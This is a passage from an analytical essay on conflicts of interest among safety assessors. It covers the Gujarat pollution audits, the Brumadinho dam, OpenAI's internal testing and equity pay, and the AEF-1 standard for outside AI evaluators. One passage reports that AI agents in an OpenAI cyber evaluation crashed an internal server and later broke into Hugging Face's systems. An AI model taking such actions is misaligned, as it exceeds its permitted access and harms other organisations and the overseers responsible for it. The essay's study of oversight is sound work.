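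In Gujarat, the auditors measured quantities that had legal limits, and someone else could repeat the measurements within days. At Brumadinho, a re-check would have found TÜV SÜD's safety factor of 1.09 fairly accurate, since Potamos had calculated 1.06, so paying for accuracy, as in Gujarat, would have rewarded TÜV SÜD. Two other changes would have been more useful. If a minimum safety factor of 1.3 had been fixed in advance, the dam would have failed the assessment. If Vale had not been free to change assessors, it would have had to deal with Potamos's result.

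### Other ways to pay an assessor

The safeguards in Gujarat's old system failed because plants still hired their own auditors. The case also shows a weakness in rules, including some for outside evaluators of AI, that limit the share of revenue an assessor may earn from one client. Audit firms in Gujarat could work for many plants, but all of those plants wanted clean reports. A revenue limit makes it easier for an assessor to withstand losing one angry client, but it doesn't protect the assessor if a reputation for strictness puts off the others.

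There are several ways to take hiring or payment away from the company.

| Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | What improves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies, through a pool | The body that runs the pool | No company can withhold the fee | Somebody must set the right fee |
| The company, at a fixed rate | A public authority | The company cannot shop for an assessor | The authority has interests of its own |
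| An insurer | The insurer | The payer loses money if the system fails | The insurer cares only about losses it covers |
| Investors or other users of the finding | Those users | The payer wants an accurate finding | People who do not pay may see nothing |

**Pooled fees** are closest to the Gujarat system, but the researchers raised the money for the trial themselves, so it did not test a levy on the plants. By their figures, a permanent version would have cost each plant about 21,000 rupees more than an ordinary audit, plus perhaps 5,000 for re-checks. For all 473 plants, that comes to around $250,000 a year before administrative costs, which seems cheap for the results.

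Setting the assessor's fee is difficult without a market. If it is too low, assessors will cut corners, and if it is too high, companies will overpay. A pool works best with many members. If 473 plants shared the cost equally, each would supply about 0.2 percent of the money. With five AI developers, each would supply 20 percent, and the people running a voluntary pool would worry if one threatened to leave.

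**Government assignment** stops a company from doing what Vale did when it replaced a firm that refused to sign. But the authority must itself be independent, and the Ministry of Defence and the FAA were not always independent. An official who wants a mine to stay open for its taxes and jobs could steer the work to a lenient firm. Random selection would prevent this, but only if there are enough competent assessors. Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms during the trial, all using standard methods. If only three firms were suitable, a company could expect to get the same one again soon, and the draw might assign a specialist in one kind of system to assess another.

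Insurers have a more direct reason to want an accurate assessment, because they pay when something goes wrong. The Hartford Steam Boiler company has inspected the boilers it insures since the nineteenth century. However, an insurer has no financial stake in losses above the policy's limit. If a policy on a dam paid at most €100 million, a collapse that caused €100 million of damage would cost the insurer as much as one that caused the €600 million that the claimants in Munich are demanding. An insurer could also exclude the most dangerous risks, and would then have no reason to assess them. Competition for customers might tempt insurers to ask for less evidence too, although a lenient insurer would at least bear some of the cost.

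**Payment by users** has some support from research on credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This is useful evidence that the size of the fee matters, though it comes from finance rather than safety. It would be hard to get the people living below a dam to pay for an assessment, and each of them would benefit from one that somebody else paid for.

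A smaller reform is to let the client choose the assessor but require it to pay in advance. In 2008 New York's attorney general made an agreement with credit rating agencies that required companies to pay for ratings this way. The client then cannot withhold the fee after an unwelcome finding. It can still hire a different assessor next time, and prosecutors say that the threat at Brumadinho was to take the contract away.

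AI developers have not settled on any of these models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that developers can already influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. They propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, and cooling-off periods in both directions. Appendix G covers the risks of "auditee pays" models and the alternatives, which they say the field should explore urgently.

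But none of the eight next steps they recommend would change who pays for an audit. One is for governments to rule on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from policies. Insurers could not take on much of the work until this happened. Several of the authors belong to organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and might gain from more auditing, but this gives them no obvious reason to prefer one payment model over another.

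The recommendation most like the Gujarat reforms is for companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public checks on the quality of audits. These checks could discourage careless work, as the re-checks in Gujarat did. But Duflo and colleagues expected such checks to be weak when companies choose and pay their own auditors, as AI companies might continue to do.

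## OpenAI: short testing periods and safety staff who own shares

AI companies do much of their own safety testing, so the people who judge a model often work for and own shares in the company that made it. Changing who pays outside auditors would not affect these employees. Journalists have documented two pressures on them at OpenAI: some have had a week or less to test a model, and some own shares worth many years' salary.

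OpenAI's preparedness team tests new models for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. In 2024 the team rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company could release a model only if it scored medium or below once safeguards were in place. The team is close to an internal assessor, because other teams build the models it judges.

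### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. In July, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the preparedness tests into one week. Three people, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, said that some of the safety team had felt pressure to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." Before testing began, the company had already invited employees to a launch party.

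A representative of the preparedness team, also anonymous, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete the tests. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and would allow more time in future. These accounts are compatible, because nobody said the team had skipped a test or altered a rating. The employees who complained had expected the model to pass, but they objected that the company had treated the tests as an afterthought. GPT-4o scored low in three risk categories and borderline medium in the fourth, so it was not close to the rating that would have blocked its release.

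The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the test results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that the schedule would leave the group limited time to analyse them. This made the short testing period riskier, because reviewers in a hurry are less likely to notice problems the testers missed.

OpenAI did take one useful precaution. In April, the team's representative and company leaders agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This made it easier for a tester to report a problem, because OpenAI would not have had to cancel the launch.

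Outside testers had more time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 external "red teamers" (people who try to provoke harmful behaviour) had access to versions of the model from early March to late June, starting about ten weeks before the launch. But these versions were at different stages of training, so their work only partly substituted for a longer test of the finished model.

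### Days for later models

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check o3, a model designed to reason through problems in steps. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. Eight people familiar with the testing told the newspaper that it had become less thorough. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work.

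Former staff also told the newspaper that OpenAI often tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. Another criticism was that it had done too little testing of models given extra training for a dangerous task. Such tests can reveal abilities that ordinary questions miss, but they take time and specialist staff, so they are an obvious thing to leave out when the schedule is short.

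OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations faster, and that the versions it tested were essentially the same as those it released. It was also confident that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation reasonably explains part of the change, because a computer can run thousands of known tests overnight. It helps less with the problem the GPT-4 tester described, where people did not yet know what to look for.

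METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, also said publicly that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple tools. Most of the newspaper's sources, by contrast, were anonymous. METR's statement is about the limits of its own work and does not show that OpenAI reached a wrong conclusion.

A few days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI also revised its testing rules to say that it might "adjust" its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). An evaluator could then find the same danger as before, and the company could accept it because of a rival's release.

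By late 2026, outside researchers were publicly complaining more about access than time. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, said none of the outside assessors OpenAI had just admitted could read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI said it expected to "deepen these relationships over time". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but judged it fell short of the employee-level access chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September. Without such access, outside assessors depend more on what the company's own evaluators choose to show them.

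### How staff own and sell shares

OpenAI pays its employees partly in equity, which typically vests over four years. Employees earn the right to keep part of a grant after each period of work, and they lose the unvested part if they leave early. Before the company restructured in October 2025, the grants were "profit participation units", which gave staff a claim on future profits.

OpenAI is not listed on a stock exchange, so employees who want to sell their shares have mostly had to wait for a tender offer, a company-organised sale in which investors buy shares from staff. In October 2025, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion, up from $157 billion in a sale in late 2024. Only people who had held their shares for at least two years could take part in the 2025 sale, so an evaluator who wanted to sell to remove a conflict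 of interest might not have been allowed to.

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. A particular safety evaluator may receive much less, since a few highly paid researchers can raise the average considerably. But even a quarter of that amount, about $375,000, would be more than most people earn in a year.

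The value has probably grown since. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, put the stake held by OpenAI's parent non-profit at close to $200 billion in September 2026. If this was still about 26 percent of the company, as it was after the restructuring, OpenAI was worth roughly $770 billion. The group also noted reports of a stock-market listing in 2027 or sooner. A listing would eventually make shares easier to sell, but until then employees have a reason to care about any finding that might delay it.

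### The exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI could also use equity to keep former employees quiet. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that month that the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Company documents that Piper later published gave OpenAI the power to cancel vested units and to exclude former employees from tender offers, which could leave them unable to sell their shares.

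Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI and no longer trusted it to act responsibly, left without signing its exit papers. He expected to give up equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. Altman apologised for the terms and said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days, OpenAI said it would not take back vested equity in future, removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. In June 2024, CNBC reported that former staff could also take part in tender offers on the same terms as current staff.

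The threat of losing vested equity could silence former staff even if, as Altman stated, OpenAI had never taken any back. The agreements applied after an assessment was over, so they did not directly reward a favourable finding. However, anyone who had seen a manager soften a finding before May 2024 and then left had a strong financial reason not to mention it. The lack of such accounts from that period is therefore weak evidence that managers did not soften findings.

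### An evaluator with 15 years' salary in shares

To see how these terms could affect a finding, suppose an evaluator earns $300,000 a year and owns $3 million in vested shares, with another $1.5 million still to vest. The shares total $4.5 million, or 15 years' salary.

An adverse finding would delay a major release and lower the value of the shares by 2 percent, costing the evaluator $90,000. Suppose the finding also has a 5 percent chance of damaging relations so badly that the evaluator leaves before the remaining shares vest. The expected loss is 5 percent of $1.5 million, or $75,000. The total expected cost to the evaluator is $165,000, more than half a year's salary.

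Approving the model could also cost the evaluator money. If there is a 1 percent chance that the model causes an accident that cuts the share value by 30 percent, the evaluator's expected loss is $13,500. An adverse finding would be the better financial choice only if the chance of such an accident exceeded about 12 percent.

A delay would probably reduce the value of a company the size of OpenAI only slightly, whereas one missed launch could make the options of Koopman's robotaxi assessor worthless. But the OpenAI evaluator's stake is so large that even a small percentage drop would be a lot of money, and much of what the evaluator could lose comes from the risk of leaving early.

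| What the evaluator holds | Loss from lower share price | Expected loss from leaving early | Total cost of an adverse finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the shares | $90,000 | $75,000 | $165,000 |
| Only the unvested shares, after selling the rest | $30,000 | $75,000 | $105,000 |
| A fixed cash sum in place of the unvested shares | $0 | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| The same cash, payable even if the evaluator leaves after an adverse finding | $0 | $0 | $0 |

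The usual remedy for such a conflict is to sell the vested shares, but this removes only about a third of the cost. The last arrangement removes all of it but would need limits, because an evaluator who already planned to leave could gain by writing an adverse finding before leaving.

OpenAI has made one change in this direction, though it applies to all employees, not just evaluators. In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was dropping its rule that new staff had to work for six months before any equity vested, so that they could take risks without fear of losing their first shares. A new evaluator who reports bad findings during those first six months therefore has a little less to lose.

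The 2024 reform mattered more to anyone who wanted to speak publicly. Under the old exit terms, this evaluator could have lost $3 million in vested shares, equal to ten years' salary, by leaving and refusing to stay silent. The evaluator would lose the $1.5 million in unvested shares on leaving in either case.

### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. If the evidence is not good enough, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

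The review before internal deployment is important because the risk rises sharply at that point, well before the public can use the model. During research, OpenAI trains the model without an internet connection. Once employees start using it for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. For GPT-4o, staff described pressure from the public launch date. An earlier review lets evaluators object before the company has announced a date.

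OpenAI also wants developers to write safety cases, but has not made full ones compulsory. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, already commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could make that justification fail. Such a written record makes it harder to quietly soften a finding, provided someone without a stake in the launch can read it.

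Three groups have a say in these decisions. One is the Safety Advisory Group, which may check the decision at each stage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, describes it as an internal group of company leaders who recommend safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. In Koopman's terms, a "no" from this group is advice that senior managers may ignore.

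The Safety and Security Committee, part of the non-profit's board, can overrule those managers. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee can require safeguards and halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and had met no resistance. Its requests for more information had also delayed other models.

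A veto is useful only if the committee learns about a problem in time. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff to oversee the company. The members presumably rely heavily on evaluations by employees who own shares. All the non-profit's directors except Kolter also sit on the company's board.

Since the restructuring, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. This rule deals most directly with equity, but it does not cover the shares of the employees who test the models. The non-profit also has a financial interest in OpenAI. If its stake is worth $200 billion, a 1 percent fall in OpenAI's value would cost it $2 billion that it could have spent on charitable work. The directors do not own that money, but they may still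 feel protective of it.

The section headings in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* cover containment, alignment tests, monitoring, and incident response and disclosure. None mentions pay, shares or conflicts of interest. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published two days earlier about outside assessors, does have a heading on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Inside reviewers probably have more money at stake, so they need such rules at least as much.

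Some of the new controls do not depend on anyone's judgement, which protects them from these conflicts. If OpenAI's monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the system stops the work automatically, so an employee who owns shares does not have to decide whether the problem is serious enough to interrupt an expensive training run.

### Did the pressure change a finding?

The reporting on GPT-4o and o3 describes pressure and less thorough testing, but it identifies no rating that OpenAI changed to meet a deadline. A tester who runs out of time can report every result honestly and still miss a danger. Readers could not detect this kind of bias from the final report, because the missing result was never produced.

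OpenAI has also published findings that were inconvenient for it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's next model was its first to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability and needed stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI had already paused some of its training for two weeks in August, partly because it expected this result. The finding is good evidence that OpenAI's evaluators can reach an unwelcome conclusion. A finding that a safeguard had failed would be more impressive, though, because reporting great skill at hacking also promotes the model's capabilities.

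Earlier that summer, on 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's cybersecurity evaluations but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Its models then broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

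Both decisions favoured carrying on, and both look wrong in hindsight. A launch schedule or concern about the company's value could have influenced them, but so could an honest failure to understand what the agents were doing. The Not For Private Gain report does not show which did. OpenAI could provide better evidence by keeping evaluators' first ratings alongside the final ones. It could also have people without shares repeat a random sample of the tests, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

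## AEF-1 and the other rules for outside evaluators of AI

Many outside evaluators have ties to the AI industry even if they own no shares in the companies whose models they test. Some used to work for those companies, and some depend partly on donations from the companies' employees. All of them need a company's permission to examine a model before its release. When OpenAI and Anthropic expanded their work with outside evaluators in autumn 2026, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported widespread questions about the field's independence. The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, forbids a few of these ties and requires disclosure of some others.

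### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of organisations that assess AI. Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI models and builds tools for examining them, founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists seven other founding members, including METR, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. The forum published AEF-1, whose full title is "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations", on 4 December 2025.

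Much of the standard concerns working conditions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) describes it as a check on whether a particular evaluation had enough access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about its methods. Evaluators should at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally to study its internal workings. They also need enough time and computing power, and control over how they present the results. Evaluators can therefore fall short of AEF-1 without any conflict of interest. Some testers of OpenAI's o3, for example, had less than a week to do their work.

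Section 2.2 of AEF-1 covers control by the "system provider", the company whose AI is being assessed. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critical review of the standard, quotes the condition that the provider "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish a conflict of interest policy and follow it. Section 2.4 requires them to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the particular evaluation, including equity stakes, funding and current jobs. Brundage and colleagues cite AEF-1 for the further rule that payment should not depend on the results.

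The evaluator answers a checklist of questions based on these provisions, including whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the provider or a direct competitor. A "yes" would not by itself disqualify the evaluator, because Section 2.4 is a rule about disclosure. By contrast, the EU's model rules for notified bodies prohibit staff from making, owning or selling the products they assess.

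Disclosure suits a young field because organisations can adopt it at once, although Bazerman doubted that publicising a conflict helps much.

The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for more in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories. They were responding to AI companies that had called for "embedding" evaluators, which means letting them work inside the company. The signatories wanted embedded evaluators to have the access of highly privileged employees, and AI companies not to own or govern these evaluators or do other significant business with them. They also wanted companies to embed several organisations, let them publish their disagreements, and let evaluators speak directly to the board. A company should be able to redact findings only for a limited time and for a short list of reasons, such as security and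 privacy, according to the signatories. The letter is only a request, and its signatories signed as individuals.

### How Transluce applies the standard

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026, is meant to satisfy section 2.3. It applies to employees, board members and contractors whom Transluce's staff directly supervise. Transluce refuses money that would give a funder editorial control or put a subject off limits, and as an organisation it holds no equity in AI developers. It may accept payment from a developer for an evaluation, but it must disclose the payment and require the developer to do the same. It had carried out no paid evaluations as of the update.

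The policy also commits Transluce to publishing the share of its revenue that comes from AI developers and their employees. In 2025, 32 percent came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. None came from the companies themselves.

No manager at Anthropic can cancel these donations, which makes them safer than fees. But Transluce would lose almost a third of its income if the donors stopped giving, and its staff know where the donors work. The imbalance between the two companies also matters when Transluce evaluates an OpenAI model, because employees of OpenAI's main rival have given it about five times as much as OpenAI's own employees have. Transluce promises to disclose funding from a developer's immediate competitors and their employees alongside its findings, so readers can take this into account.

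The 38 percent is a minimum for money linked to the industry, because Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. The figure leaves out a donor who had left Anthropic a month before giving and an investor who had never worked at an AI company.

Transluce is stricter about individuals than AEF-1. Staff who run or oversee a public evaluation must report potential conflicts, and Transluce may recuse them or have someone else review their work. It always recuses anyone who works for the developer or has a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse, spousal equivalent or dependant.

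However, the policy does not define "significant", so it is unclear whether a few thousand dollars of shares would count. Recusal is compulsory only for stakes in the developer under evaluation, so an employee with shares in Anthropic could still evaluate OpenAI's models if Transluce considered extra scrutiny sufficient. Compulsory recusal also applies only to people who carry out an evaluation, while the duty to report covers those who oversee one as well, so a board member with a large stake would have to declare it but would not automatically have to step aside.

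### Stricter rules and the shortage of experts

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed barring lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit and requiring everyone else on the audit to disclose any they hold. Direct equity excludes shares held through an index fund, since many people own these funds without choosing the companies in them. They also proposed that audit firms keep auditing separate from consulting, and that a public register list auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. Outsiders could then check an auditor's declaration against the register and notice omissions.

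The paper also proposes cooling-off periods, which would weaken any loyalty auditors have to a former employer and the temptation to use an audit to impress a possible future one.

Audit firms should also not depend too heavily on one client. Rules in other fields often cap each client's share at 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI may need a higher cap because it has so few frontier developers. Transluce's policy names seven companies as examples of such developers. A firm that earned all its revenue equally from those seven would get 14.3 percent from each, which is under the 15 percent cap but over the 10 percent one. With six such clients, it would exceed both. A firm could stay under the cap more easily by also auditing smaller AI companies.

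The authors mainly worry that strict rules would leave too few auditors. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it, often because they used to work there. Former employees of a private company, such as OpenAI, may also be unable to sell their shares at short notice.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a recent employee could serve as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task while somebody else leads the audit. Any such exception would need a justification and prominent disclosure. They recognise that the lead auditor might lead in name only while a subcontractor does all the real work. To address this, they suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

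The lead auditor's signature helps only if they understand the work. If the subcontractor is the only person who can judge whether a safeguard against bioweapons is adequate, the subcontractor effectively decides the finding. A second specialist with no shares could check that judgement, and finding one should be easier than staffing a whole audit. The shortage of specialists justifies temporary exceptions for particular skills, but it is a poor reason to let the person in charge keep their shares.

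| Interest | AEF-1 | Transluce | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's shares in the company | Disclosure | Recusal if "significant" | Forbidden for lead auditors, disclosed by others |
| Current job at the company | Disclosure | Recusal | Incompatible with a third-party audit |
| Recent job at the company | No specific question | No specific rule | Cooling-off period, or a narrow technical role |
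| Dependence on one source of money | Disclosure | Yearly disclosure of the developer-linked share | A limit on revenue from one client |

### Bak-Coleman's objections

In November 2026, the researcher Bak-Coleman argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that the forum's members, by then twelve, were too closely tied to the AI industry to count as independent. Some people involved in the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman then reviewed the standard in a second post on 3 December.

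One complaint is that AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the conflict of interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is about one page. The comparison is a little unfair, since AEF-1 also covers access, resources and methods. But nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI, and Bak-Coleman thinks the forum ignored decades of experience in medicine, where editors had already closed the same loopholes.

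The checklist's employment question covers only staff who work for the company "simultaneously", so an evaluator who resigned from the company last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman describes three cases. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks and contributed to GPT-4o's system card later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on a report that covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist omits the earlier job. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". These cases don't show that anyone softened a finding.

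Section 2.4's general duty arguably requires evaluators to disclose a pending job offer even if the checklist doesn't ask about it. But people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it, so the objection is strong. The forum could easily meet it by adding two questions, one about jobs and consulting in the past four years and one about current offers or discussions.

**Relatives and friends.** Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator, Andy, who co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, leaves, and then evaluates the company. No specific question in the checklist would reveal her stake. Transluce's policy has a similar gap. It also requires recusal over the interests of a spouse, spousal equivalent or dependant, but an adult sister is usually none of these.

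A rule about friends would be hard to apply in a field this small, where many evaluators have friends at several AI companies. Parents, siblings and adult children are easier to define, and an evaluator should know if one of them founded the company.

**Future access.** Andy also worries that the company will not invite him back if his evaluation isn't glowing. AEF-1's rule on payment does not address this, because the reward would be another evaluation rather than a fee. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors may believe their future work or access depends on favourable findings even when their payment does not.

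Adan and colleagues explain that a standard like AEF-1 is badly placed to solve this because it covers one evaluation at a time and assumes that the evaluator already has enough access to be worth checking. Their framework covers what happens between evaluations, including who can withdraw the model, the computing power or the money. They applied it to twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the resources to run them had at most partial independence.

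The study found a similar division of labour in joint tests by government institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the published record does not show Kenya running any models. The study is about unequal resources and did not test whether AI companies punish critics. But an evaluator who relies on a company for both the model and the computing power is in a weak position if the company stops cooperating.

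The forum's September letter partly answers the objection. Its signatories asked companies not to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and called for funding that would continue after such a conclusion. But it would be as hard to prove that a refusal to renew was retaliation as to prove that a Boeing certifier's small raise was. A fixed term of several years, with access guaranteed until it ends, would protect evaluators better than a promise of fair treatment.

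**Donors.** In the November post, Bak-Coleman mapped ties among AI companies, evaluators and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and time to do the most good. According to the post, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that set up or support evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the charity were called "Carboniferous Giving".

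This objection is mainly about independence in appearance. Bak-Coleman judges the forum's members by the test in METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would trust an assessment materially less. He anticipates the replies that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares, and answers that the structure is the problem, whatever any one person has done.

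Selling shares does matter for independence in fact, however, because a donor who has sold no longer profits from a favourable finding. The map shows that money and people are connected but not how strongly, and a small grant from a charity with many donors would put much less pressure on an evaluator than funding that makes up a third of its income. Adan and colleagues even count philanthropic grants as resources that the evaluator controls, because the funder cannot withdraw them at will during the grant. But that protection ends with the grant, and an evaluator that needs another one has the same reason to please its funder as a firm has to please a client whose contract is up for renewal.

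Some of the connections reflect shared beliefs about the dangers of AI. By Bero and Grundy's criteria, such a belief is an interest but not a conflict, and it would probably make an evaluator harsher. The donors' financial stakes deserve more scrutiny. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed. Transluce's published percentages don't show those stakes, because they cover only developers and their current employees. Asking every large donor about AI investments would be a modest addition.

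### A rival's stake in the evaluator

Bak-Coleman also objects that section 2.2 rules out control by the company under assessment but not by its competitors. OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic's models, or Anthropic an evaluator of OpenAI's, without breaking that rule. However, section 2.4(3) would require the evaluator to disclose a competitor's equity stake.

In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. In November 2026, OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow the company to continue the work. Bak-Coleman points out that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

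Goodfire's incentives could conflict. Its investor Anthropic competes with OpenAI and might benefit from a damaging finding, while Goodfire itself presumably wants OpenAI to keep it on, which is a reason to be lenient. These pressures would cancel out only by luck. To judge the conflict, readers would need to know the size of Anthropic's stake and the rights that came with it, as well as the investor's name, because a large stake with a board seat would give them good reason to distrust Goodfire's findings and a small stake without one would give them little.

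Those rights might include information about Goodfire's business. Brundage and colleagues mention the concern that an auditor shared by several AI companies could pass secrets between them. An embedded assessor may see a lot of confidential material, so OpenAI has its own reasons to insist that none of it reaches Goodfire's investors. The stake could also undermine an honest finding, because if Goodfire reported a serious fault in an OpenAI model, OpenAI could attribute the report to Anthropic's investment.

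Medical guideline panels can draw on an expert's knowledge while limiting the effect of a conflict of interest. In their guidelines, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a tie to the maker of a competing product as relevant. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. Similarly, Goodfire could run its tests and publish the results while an assessor with no tie to either company decided whether the model was safe enough. This would require more than one assessor, as the forum recommends in its letter.

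The letter is broader than section 2.2 because its signatories wanted no frontier AI company to own or govern an embedded evaluator. But they did not define ownership, so it is unclear whether a minority stake like Anthropic's would count.

### What governments require

Under AEF-1, evaluators declare their own independence, but some American states have decided that officials should check it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reviews laws on "independent verification organizations", expert bodies that a government would license to assess AI.

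In September 2026, California passed SB 813, the first full framework for such bodies. An organisation can apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation and must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. This resembles the UL 4600 rule that an outside body must confirm an assessor's independence, and it should be harder to satisfy than a checklist the evaluator completes alone. But SB 813 does not require developers to hire a designated organisation. A second Californian bill, AB 1405, will require anyone who audits AI systems to join a state register by 2029.

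Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit of their catastrophic risk assessments every year from 2028. The auditors must be qualified professionals from outside the company. Unless the state also controls who chooses the auditors, developers will be able to look for a lenient one, as plants in Gujarat could.

| Measure | Status | What it does about assessors | Must developers be assessed? |
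|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Passed | State designates organisations that demonstrate independence | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Requires independent, qualified outside auditors | Yes, yearly from 2028 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed | State may select up to five organisations for a pilot | Pilot only |
| Ohio HB 628 | Proposed | Voluntary licence for those independent of the AI industry | No |
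| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Proposed | Licensing through the Commerce Department | Yes, every six months |

The effect of these measures depends on what "independent" means. Under Ohio's bill, an organisation would have to demonstrate independence from the AI industry to get a licence. Transluce received 38 percent of its 2025 revenue from employees of AI developers but none from the developers themselves, so without a fuller definition, an official could defensibly accept or reject it.

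Many of the bills acknowledge that no settled standards exist for assessing AI or its assessors, and they rely on existing guidance. AEF-1 is an obvious candidate for that guidance. If regulators adopted its checklist unchanged, an evaluator could get a licence without being asked about recent jobs or pending job offers.

Kalkar and colleagues warn more generally that requiring assessments before designing the institutions properly could let the industry capture its overseers. They see an early sign of this in the enthusiasm for embedded evaluators, whose work they think could serve developers more than the public. Two of them work for an organisation that evaluates AI, and they argue for extending independent evaluation to ordinary business uses of AI, which would create more work for such organisations. Their concern is still reasonable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting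 Third-Party AI Assessment Right* also cautions that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people. The centre is itself a member of the AI Evaluator Forum.

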